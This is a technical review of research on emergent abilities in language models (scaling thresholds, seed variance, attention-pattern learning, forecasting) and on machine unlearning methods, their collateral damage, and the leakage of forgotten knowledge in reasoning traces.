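$$\text{performance}(L)=\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L<\eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. For models trained on a fixed amount of text, the loss follows the scaling law $L(N)=L_\infty+(N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. Setting this equal to $\eta$ and solving for $N$ gives the smallest model that has the ability:

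$$N_{\min}=N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

A threshold in loss thus becomes a threshold in size, like those in the 2022 catalogue, but the size is very sensitive to the loss. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, a threshold half as far above $L_\infty$ would require a model about ten times as large. Two tasks that a model learns at nearly the same loss could therefore seem to emerge at very different sizes.

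The definition might also explain why the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than larger models on some BIG-Bench tasks, if it had learned more from its text. We can't check this by comparing published losses, because the loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. For the same reason, the threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' own models. They found the same close relation between loss and scores on other tasks in two openly released model families, Pythia and LLaMA, but couldn't test the threshold in either. The largest Pythia model never rose above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released intermediate checkpoints.

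### Training the same model many times

A typical scaling plot contains one trained model per size, but training involves chance. The parameters start at random values, and the training examples come in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both, so a different seed gives a different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained and compared hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

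In one task, the researchers trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers backwards, starting with the units, and had hints that marked the position of each digit. The smallest models all failed on the longer sums. At many of the larger sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of models that mostly had not. As size increased further, more models were in the successful cluster.

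The most common result therefore jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the average accuracy rose much more smoothly. If a share $\pi(N)$ of the models of size $N$ succeed, then

$$\text{average accuracy}=\pi(N)\,a_{\text{success}}+\bigl(1-\pi(N)\bigr)\,a_{\text{failure}},$$

where $a_{\text{success}}$ and $a_{\text{failure}}$ are the average accuracies of the two clusters. This average rises gradually as long as $\pi(N)$ does. A single model, by contrast, usually scores near one of the two values and seldom near the average.

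Suppose a model's chance of success at five increasing sizes is 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 72% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success. The switch could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and another researcher repeating the experiment might find a different threshold. There is a 27% chance that at least one model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. The researchers would have to train many models at each size to see that the underlying chance had risen steadily.

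Zhao and colleagues found both sharp and nearly straight curves in the same experiment, depending on the seed. On their second task, counting from one number to another, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider. Accuracy among the successful models rose throughout, so the dip in the average came from a temporary fall in the chance of success.

Only the appearance of the successful cluster was still abrupt. On addition, it appeared when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens). On counting, one-layer models never handled longer sequences, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity that a task requires. The minimum can be well below the size at which most models succeed, so a plot with one model per size may greatly overstate how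 large a model has to be.

Accuracy on whole sums is an exact-match score, which could have produced the two clusters by itself. To check, the researchers averaged the highest single-token loss in each answer over the test. This measure is continuous, and unlike an average over all tokens, it doesn't hide one bad error among many correct digits. The addition models still formed two clusters, but on counting, the unsuccessful models were more spread out.

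### Two clusters on MMLU

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a released model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the values in its final attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of web text and MMLU questions. They repeated the process with 80 seeds for each mixture.

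With 5% MMLU data, most models scored near 0% on the test. With 10%, they split into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or higher. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored at or above roughly the level of guessing. A larger version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not split at 10%. The clusters at 10% also appeared in the negative log-likelihood, a continuous measure of how little probability the model gives to the correct answers. A statistical test for more than one peak gave a p-value below 0.001. The models' ordinary training loss had only one peak, so the split was specific to the task.

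The two clusters differed mostly in the form of the answer. A model that scores near 0%, far below the level of guessing, is failing to give a valid option at all. The jump in the 2022 catalogue was different, because GPT-3's smaller versions already scored about 25% on MMLU, the level of guessing, and the surprise was the rise above it. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions in the required form, but it is much weaker evidence about when a model learns enough to answer them correctly.

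Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the jumps on MMLU to learning this format. That is probably not the whole explanation. Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, improved from the start, even though it also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt.

The substitute for retraining also has limits. All 80 models inherited most of their parameters from one finished model, so they varied less than 80 separately trained models would. The researchers also produced the split by changing the share of MMLU data, which is only analogous to changing the scale of pre-training.

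Another experiment did train its models from scratch, on simple artificial English. The models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model might instead learn to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, a rule that also fits every question in the training data. Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different questions. Most models with six layers scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule consistently, but the rule they learned still depended on the random seed.

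### What changes inside a model

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models during training and traced sudden gains on simple tasks to parts of the network called attention heads.

For each token in a text, an attention head gives that token and the earlier ones weights that add up to 1, and combines information from them in those proportions. If $S$ is the table of weights, called the attention pattern, and $V$ holds the information at each position, the head's output is $SV$. A language model has many heads in each layer, and training determines what each one attends to.

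Attention heads often have to work together. Suppose a prompt contains a string that ends in "8 9", followed by the same string without its final 9. To supply the missing 9, one head can record at each position which token came just before it. The prompt now ends in 8, so a second head looks for an earlier token that came just after an 8, and copies that token, the 9. If either head is missing, this method fails.

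Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different seeds for each size and 154 checkpoints from each run. They tested this copying task and three others: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Each task consisted of a single prompt. They counted a model as having the ability if, at the end of training, it gave the correct next token the highest probability.

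On the copying task, some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the tasks earlier on average, although the timing varied widely between seeds. The probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. After the first few hundred steps, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training, but it could have been gradual within that interval.

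To find the cause, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values during a run with values from another run. They gave the prompt to the first checkpoint that could solve it and recorded the attention patterns. They then gave the same prompt to the previous checkpoint, but replaced a chosen head's pattern $S$ with the recorded pattern $S'$. The head's output became $S'V$, where $V$ is the earlier checkpoint's own information, and the rest of the model ran with the earlier checkpoint's parameters.

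They did this for one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the correct token, and then patched the best ones together, up to 16 at once. Patching one head was not enough, but with more heads patched, the earlier checkpoint could solve the task and made up most of the difference in probability. This suggests that most of what the model needed was already in place and that the heads were not yet attending to the right tokens. It is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed the attention patterns and observed the effect. However, they chose the heads on the same prompt that they used to measure recovery, so the recovery may be smaller on other prompts.

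The ability to solve a task also emerged at different times for different prompts. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the most important heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random, so the model used some of the same heads across prompts.

An all-or-nothing scoring rule can make smooth progress look sudden, but averaging can have the opposite effect. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it can rise smoothly even if the model's answer to each question switches abruptly from wrong to right at a different point. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for smooth scaling laws, in which a model learns many separate skills abruptly and their sum looks gradual.

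### Why some attention patterns are hard to learn

Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, the model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depended on three of the original bits and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. A model that attends to only two of the three relevant bits can do no better than guess, because the third can always reverse the answer.

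The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, each time because the model had learned which bits determined another output. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the correct pattern, the flat periods disappeared. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight of the 16 bits, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help and solved the task in under 1,000 with it. With 32 bits, the models could learn almost nothing except outputs that depended on one bit or on all 32.

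In a second task, the model had to predict rows of coloured cells by inferring from earlier rows the rule that produced each row from the one before. Each new cell's colour depended on just three neighbouring cells in the previous row, but the flat period still got longer as the rows got longer. Models with more attention heads did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues think each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. That would explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably, though the researchers have not shown it for ordinary language models.

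All the Pythia models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the same explanation holds for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Multi-step reasoning involves many elementary operations in sequence, so it may not appear as suddenly as copying a token does.

### Forecasting an ability that current models lack

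An abrupt change could still be predictable. Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would emerge using only models that still scored at about chance level. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher pre-training loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on more examples moves this point to a still higher loss. A higher loss means a weaker model, so fine-tuning a weak model can provide evidence about an ability it doesn't yet show when prompted.

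They describe performance with a line that is flat and then slopes upwards:

$$\text{performance}=A\cdot\max\bigl(E(D)-L,\,0\bigr)+B.$$

Here $L$ is the pre-training loss, $B$ is the chance level, $A$ is the slope after the bend, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which the bend occurs after fine-tuning on $D$ examples. They found that the bend moves according to

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C,$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. To forecast ordinary prompted performance, they extend this curve down to the number of examples in the prompt, as if the model had trained on just that handful.

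Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared the forecasts with the performance of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. For each task, the table shows how much more compute went into the first model past the bend than into the weakest set of models that still gave a successful forecast.

| Task | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
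| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, which is a fairly generous margin in terms of model size. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 family, they estimated that reducing the loss by a further 0.15 would require a model of about 325 billion parameters, while the largest one available had 70 billion. With the full set of 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1.

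The LLaMA 2 forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The three released models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them on the first attempt. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on. Their successful forecasts were all for abilities that existing larger models already had.

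They don't know why fine-tuning moves the bend. It might speed up a change that further pre-training would have brought about, or it might bring out an ability that the model already has in a hidden form. (The same uncertainty returns with unlearning, which may erase an ability or only suppress it.)

Forecasting is easier when small models succeed occasionally. Hu et al. (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled many answers from each model to measure very low success rates. They report predicting a 2.4-billion-parameter model's performance on code generation to within 0.05% before they trained it. They also found tasks on which improvement sped up with scale, which a standard scaling law could not fit. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of the compute, but the smaller models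 already showed those abilities.

### Three claims about emergence

People often use "emergence" to make three claims at once: that a score jumps as models grow, that an individual model changes abruptly, and that the change is impossible to predict. None of these claims implies the others. In their work on wrong options, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smooth measure can be hard to predict, and Snell and colleagues predicted sharp bends.

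Many published scores jump, for reasons that include strict scoring, wide gaps between model sizes and training one model per size. There is also good evidence, at least for multiple-choice exams, that some abilities stay at chance on continuous measures before they improve. Two research groups found this in different families of models, and in both cases the scores then climbed gradually.

The evidence that a single model can change abruptly is strong for small models and simple tasks, because Baherwani and colleagues could cause the change by patching. Zhao and colleagues' clusters are consistent with this but don't show how quickly any one model went from failure to success. For multi-step reasoning in large models, the question is still open. Du and colleagues saw scores rise gradually on GSM8K, but an average over more than a thousand problems could hide many sudden changes.

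Snell and colleagues predicted emergence on four tasks, so the claim that it cannot be predicted is too strong. But they predicted it only for models trained with two to four times as much compute as the ones they worked from, and on tasks whose outcome was already available to check. Chance also limits prediction. If the result depends on the random seed, even a perfect forecast can give only the odds that a particular training run will succeed, and a developer usually trains its largest model once.

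## How does unlearning change a model, and why does the change spread?

Most unlearning methods are an extra round of training. The developer chooses a loss, computes its gradient and adjusts the parameters, as in pre-training but for far fewer steps. In one standard experiment, about 60 steps are enough both to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget a set of facts and to ruin the model.

### What developers want to remove

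The usual targets of unlearning are private data, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge, and the first two also raise legal problems. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in certain circumstances, and a model may have memorised such data. The *New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. Liu and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission called for the destruction of a weight-loss app from WW International because its model contained children's health data. Unlearning the data could be a less drastic remedy than destroying the app.

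Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *SoK* and found no commercial product that openly offered unlearning. They call harm to the model's other abilities the most critical obstacle to using unlearning.

The developer describes the target with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose. These don't have to come from the training data. For hazardous knowledge, they may be newly written texts on the subject. A retain set contains examples of what the model should keep. The ideal result is a retrained model, one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. The aim is to minimize the distance between the unlearned model's output probabilities, $p_u$, and the retrained model's, $p^*$.

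Since $p^*$ is usually unknown, most methods minimise a sum of two losses instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the retain set gets. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. (Developers can also leave the parameters alone and filter prompts or answers. That does little harm to other abilities, but the knowledge stays in the model.)

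### What each method pushes the model towards

TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget some. One of the answers is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait."

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, it minimises

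$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

which makes every token of the answer less likely. It doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The loss also has no lower limit. Cutting the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does every further tenfold cut, long after the model has stopped giving the answer. If training continues, the model may collapse and produce nonsense on any prompt. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe the method as notoriously unstable at scale.

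Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace the damage to a factor in the gradient. For a token with probability $p$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p,$$

so the factor $1/p$ grows as the model forgets, and training concentrates on tokens that it has already forgotten. This factor doesn't make the updates explode by itself, because $\nabla_\theta p$ shrinks along with $p$. The two effects cancel and leave a push of size $1-p$ on the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In ordinary training, that push fades as $p$ approaches 1. In gradient ascent, it gets stronger as $p$ falls and never fades. When Wang and colleagues weighted each token by a power of its own probability, so that the push did fade, the harm to other data was much smaller.

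**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent, so the retain loss is the average of $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over that set. A common alternative penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. This protects the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the correct one. Neither retain loss gives the forget loss a lower limit.

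**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) does. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, by treating each forget example as a worse answer with no better one to go with it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

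where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss can never fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example has a weight

$$w=\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

The weight starts at 1. With $\beta=1$, it falls to 0.67 when the answer is half as likely as before, and to 0.02 when the answer is a hundredth as likely, so training nearly stops pushing the answer's probability down. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight at a hundredth is still 0.77. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. How much NPO slows the collapse therefore depends on $\beta$.

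**SimNPO**, from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), removes the comparison with the original model. In NPO, every example starts with a weight of 1, even if the model barely remembered it. SimNPO instead looks at the answer's average log-probability per token. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the loss, which with the average written out is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right],$$

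where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\gamma$ affects how low the average must go before the push fades. An answer that the model already finds unlikely gets a weaker push. *Simplicity Prevails* reports better results than NPO on three benchmarks. The loss still applies to every token of the answer, including the ordinary ones.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) works on activations, the internal values that a model computes while it reads. If $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer, the loss is

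$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2,$$

where $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ sets its length. The sentence about Basil should produce activations close to $cu$, which later layers can't turn into anything meaningful. The second term keeps the activations for retained text close to their original values. The results depend heavily on the choice of layer and of $c$. Activations in deeper layers are larger, so a target that suits one layer can be much too small for another.

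**Training towards a new answer** is ordinary training, with "I don't know" or a false birthplace in place of the old answer. The loss is $-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{new}}\mid x)$, which cannot fall below zero. But a model trained to refuse may start refusing harmless questions, and one trained on false answers gives replies that are hard to tell from hallucinations. The loss also has no term for the old answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, a score for how strongly the model retained the forget texts rose from 0.60 to 0.85 after training on new answers. One likely reason is that the model learns to begin its reply differently but can still complete the old answer when given its first few words.

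| Method | What training pushes towards for the Basil example | Does the push fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Every token of the answer becomes less likely, with no preferred alternative | No |
| Gradient difference | The same, while answers in the retain set stay likely | No |
| NPO | The answer becomes much less likely than in the original model | Yes |
| SimNPO | The answer's average log-probability per token becomes low | Yes |
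| RMU | Activations move to one fixed random vector | Yes, near the target |
| New answer | "I don't know" or another city becomes likely | Yes, near certainty |

### Why the change spreads

In the sentence about Basil, only "Kuwait City, Kuwait" is worth forgetting. The words "was born in" are ordinary English that the model needs for other biographies, but gradient ascent lowers the probability of all these tokens.

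Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, tested how much of the damage comes from unlearning the ordinary words in an answer along with the unwanted ones. With NPO on TOFU, a combined score for the model's other abilities fell by 86%, from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to the words ChatGPT had marked as unwanted in each answer, the score still fell by 74%. The model's loss on the ordinary words also rose, although the objective no longer targeted them. Adding ordinary training on those words slowed the decline but did not stop it.

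The way a model turns logits into probabilities may explain why. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, its probability is

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training can lower the target token's probability by lowering its logit, $z_t$, or by raising the logits of unrelated tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that the output probabilities had moved far from the original model's on both the retained and the forgotten questions, which fits this explanation.

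Damage also spreads because the same parameters serve many purposes, so there is no separate set of weights for Basil's biography. Ren and colleagues describe evidence that a model trained to forget about theft may also lose related content, such as bomb-making. They also cite an experiment in which Thaker and colleagues put a question from the forget set next to one from the retain set in the same prompt, and the unlearned model failed to answer the retained question too. It isn't clear that the target is stored in particular parameters that could be updated alone to limit the damage. Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that changing randomly chosen regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions that seemed to store the target.

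The retain set can limit the damage, but only for what it samples. Researchers often build it from what *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* calls the neighbour set, which is close to the target (other invented authors, for example), and the world set, which covers general knowledge. Ren and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues showing that a model loses less when the retain set has the same sentence structures as the forget set. Training on "Who is the author of…" in the retain set then repairs the damage from unlearning the same words in the forget set.

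TOFU is a favourable test because its retain set closely resembles its forget set. A developer who receives a real unlearning request may not have a retain set that matches so closely. A retain set of questions about authors also contains no programs or worked calculations, so the retain loss does not measure whether the model gets worse at programming or calculation. A broader set can do better, as the 20% of English text did in the Basque experiment.

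### Measuring the spread with gradients

Wang and colleagues proposed the gradient effect, or G-effect, to measure whether a forgetting update also harms other data. Let $\mathcal{R}(D)$ be the model's ordinary prediction loss on some data $D$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the unlearning objective $\mathcal{L}_u$ changes that loss by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{R}(D)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{R}(D)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_u.$$

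The G-effect is the dot product of the gradient of the loss on $D$ and the gradient of the unlearning objective, $e=\nabla\mathcal{R}(D)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_u$. If it is negative, the unlearning step raises the loss on $D$, which is the goal when $D$ is the forget set but harmful when $D$ is data the model should keep.

Gradient ascent shows most clearly why harm is common. Its objective is the ordinary loss on the forget set with the sign reversed, so its effect on retained data is

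$$e_{\text{retain}}=-\nabla\mathcal{R}(D_{\text{retain}})^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{R}(D_{\text{forget}}).$$

Unlearning by gradient ascent harms a model's performance on the retained data whenever learning the forget set would have helped with that data. Language models learn as much as they do because texts share grammar, facts and ways of reasoning, and this overlap also causes gradient ascent on the forget set to damage what the model knows about other texts.

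In principle, the damage is avoidable. As long as the two gradients in this formula don't point in exactly the same direction, some small step will raise the loss on the forget set without raising it on the retained data. In practice, the forget loss and the retain loss often have gradients with a negative dot product, so a small step down one loss's gradient increases the other loss. This is called gradient conflict. Adding the two losses with a fixed $\lambda$ only sets the trade-off between them, though some newer methods adjust the gradients to reduce the conflict.

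Wang and colleagues tracked the G-effect while Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors. With gradient ascent, the effect on the forget set went from about zero to −350,000, and the effect on retained data followed a similar course. The effects add up over training, so when the values later returned towards zero, this only meant that little further damage was happening. The effects were largest in the early layers, which Wang and colleagues take to hold general knowledge.

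NPO had much smaller effects on both the forget set and retained data, and for $\beta$ of 1 or 2 it harmed retained data less than it affected the forget set. It tended to give more weight to examples that did little harm elsewhere, but those examples also contributed less to forgetting. RMU's forgetting came with similar harm to retained data. Training towards a new answer reduced the old knowledge only in the early steps, and later steps could restore it. Adding a retain loss to NPO helped, and the KL version helped more than ordinary training on the retain set. A third version, which holds activations in place as RMU does, had unstable effects.

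Wang and colleagues' tests of the finished models mostly agree with the G-effect, although the G-effect describes single small steps and they acknowledge that the probability of a text can be a misleading guide to what a model knows. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on the same 5% of authors, all with a KL retain loss. The first two columns give the score for how strongly the model still holds particular texts, and utility is TOFU's combined score for other abilities.

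| Method | Forget texts (lower is better) | Retained texts (higher is better) | Utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| New answer | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model even with a retain loss. When the target was only 1% of the authors, which also meant about a fifth as many training steps, utility after gradient ascent was still 0.54. After NPO and RMU, the models kept most of their other abilities as measured by utility, but their memory of the retained texts fell by about four-fifths.

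### Collateral damage and the missing comparison

A lower score after unlearning doesn't always mean that the method went wrong. Suppose a developer has to remove a large collection of licensed code. A model that had never seen it would probably also be somewhat worse at programming. Let $S$ be the score on some task outside the target. Then

$$S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{unlearned}}=(S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{retrained}})+(S_{\text{retrained}}-S_{\text{unlearned}}).$$

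The first difference on the right is the loss from not having the data, which even perfect unlearning would cause. The second is collateral damage, the loss caused by the unlearning method. If the programming score falls from 60% to 50% and a model retrained without the code would score 57%, three of the ten lost points come from the missing code and seven are collateral damage.

Researchers can seldom separate the two because they rarely have a retrained model for comparison. Retraining is expensive, and every new request would need another full training run. Outside researchers usually can't get the original training data. Even a developer who has the data may be unable to find every document that taught the model about a subject, especially if the target is a capability rather than a text. A single retrained model would also be an imperfect reference, since its abilities depend partly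 on the random seed.

TOFU avoids the problem by using invented authors, who can't have appeared in the original model's training data. Researchers can therefore "retrain" by fine-tuning the original model again on only the authors it should keep. TOFU's forget quality score tests whether the unlearned model's outputs differ from those of this retrained model. The result can be very different from that of a test of whether the model still retains the text. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a version of NPO that weights each token separately reduced a measure of how well Llama-2-7B retained the forget texts from 0.77 to 0.02, but did not improve forget quality. This may mean that the model had lost the text but still behaved differently from a model never trained on it.

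The invented authors also make the task artificial, because a few facts added by fine-tuning are easier to separate from the rest of a model than knowledge from pre-training. Ren and colleagues add that fine-tuning on such a small set can itself lower a model's scores on questions about real people and facts, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from unlearning.

Repeated unlearning requests make collateral damage more serious. Ren and colleagues calculate that if each round of unlearning reduces a model's utility by 3%, twenty rounds could reduce it by about 45%. They write that the loss per round is often much higher than 3%.

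### What the usual tests leave out

TOFU measures utility with questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. One of its scores counts how many words of the correct answer appear in the model's reply. None of this requires a model to write a program or do a calculation. WMDP, a benchmark for unlearning hazardous knowledge, checks general knowledge and fluency. Ren and colleagues point out that developers test models much more widely before release, and argue that unlearning should be considered acceptable only if those test results stay stable.

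Some scores also overlook the kind of error that matters most in long answers. TOFU's probability score is the average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

over the $T$ tokens of the correct answer. One badly predicted digit among a hundred tokens barely changes it. The calculation also supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position, so a mistake by the model never carries over into its next step.

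## How much multi-step reasoning does unlearning cost?

Large reasoning models have lost between almost none and all of their mathematical ability to unlearning. The loss depends heavily on the method and on whether the retain set includes worked reasoning. MMLU is a poor measure of this loss, because a model that can no longer solve any math problems may score about the same as one that still solves most of them.

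### Mathematics before and after unlearning

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025; not the team that proposed the G-effect) studied two models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. One is based on Llama and has 8 billion parameters, and the other is based on Qwen and has 14 billion. They tried to remove the hazardous biological knowledge tested by WMDP, using biology articles as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set.

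The researchers measured reasoning on three benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each.

After RMU, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 33.3% on AIME, from 93.8% to 72.9% on MATH-500 and from 50.0% to 40.5% on GPQA Diamond. The drop on AIME amounts to only six problems, but the drop on MATH-500 amounts to about 105, far too many to be chance. On MMLU the model fell from 73.4% to 68.2%, losing about a tenth of its margin over guessing. A model that had never read the biology articles might do a little worse on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology, but it would hardly be worse at competition mathematics, so nearly all of the loss in mathematics must be collateral damage.

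The 8-billion model, by contrast, lost more general knowledge than reasoning. Its MATH-500 score barely changed (86.0% before, 86.4% after), and its losses on the other two tests were small enough to be noise. But its MMLU score fell from 53.0% to 46.0%, so it lost a quarter of its margin over guessing. The claim that RMU seriously harms reasoning therefore depends on the larger model.

NPO reduced the 14-billion-parameter model to 0% on all three reasoning tests. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA Diamond, so the model was probably no longer producing usable answers. This is much worse than the TOFU result, where NPO left Llama-2-7B with most of its measured utility. Wang and colleagues list their training settings for RMU but not for NPO, and they don't say how much the model forgot under NPO. The result shows that NPO can destroy reasoning, but milder training might have done much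 less harm.

### The target survives in the reasoning trace

After RMU, both models answered about 31% of the WMDP questions correctly, down from 62% and 76%. These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but they may overstate how much the models forgot. In some published examples, the model works out the right option in its chain of thought and then gives a different answer.

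To find out how common this was, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini sort the traces into four groups. They counted three as leaks: traces that added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or supported the right one. The fourth was for irrelevant or repetitive text. RMU reduced the share of traces with leaks from 72.5% to 19.7% in the smaller model and from 86.5% to 31.2% in the larger. Anyone who can read the trace can therefore still get some of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, and a test of final answers won't detect the leak.

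The researchers tried two simple remedies. One made the model start its reply with an empty reasoning section, and the other added a training penalty for words such as "wait" and "but", which often mark a change of mind. Neither reduced the share of leaks by more than four percentage points. The penalty also lowered MATH-500 scores by about six points compared with RMU alone in both models, even though it was applied only to the forget set.

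### R²MU and what it recovers

Wang and colleagues then extended RMU to the traces themselves, in a method called R²MU. They split each forget text into $N$ segments and had the model write a trace $r_i$ for each. Training pushes the activations for these traces towards a random vector, as RMU does for the forget texts. A second new term holds activations in place on LIMO, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The full loss is

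$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}+a\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|h_\theta(r_i)-c\,u\right\|^2\right]+b\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{LIMO}}\left\|h_\theta(r)-h_{\text{ref}}(r)\right\|^2,$$

where $h_\theta$, $h_{\text{ref}}$, $c$ and $u$ mean the same as in RMU, $r$ is a worked solution, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two new terms.

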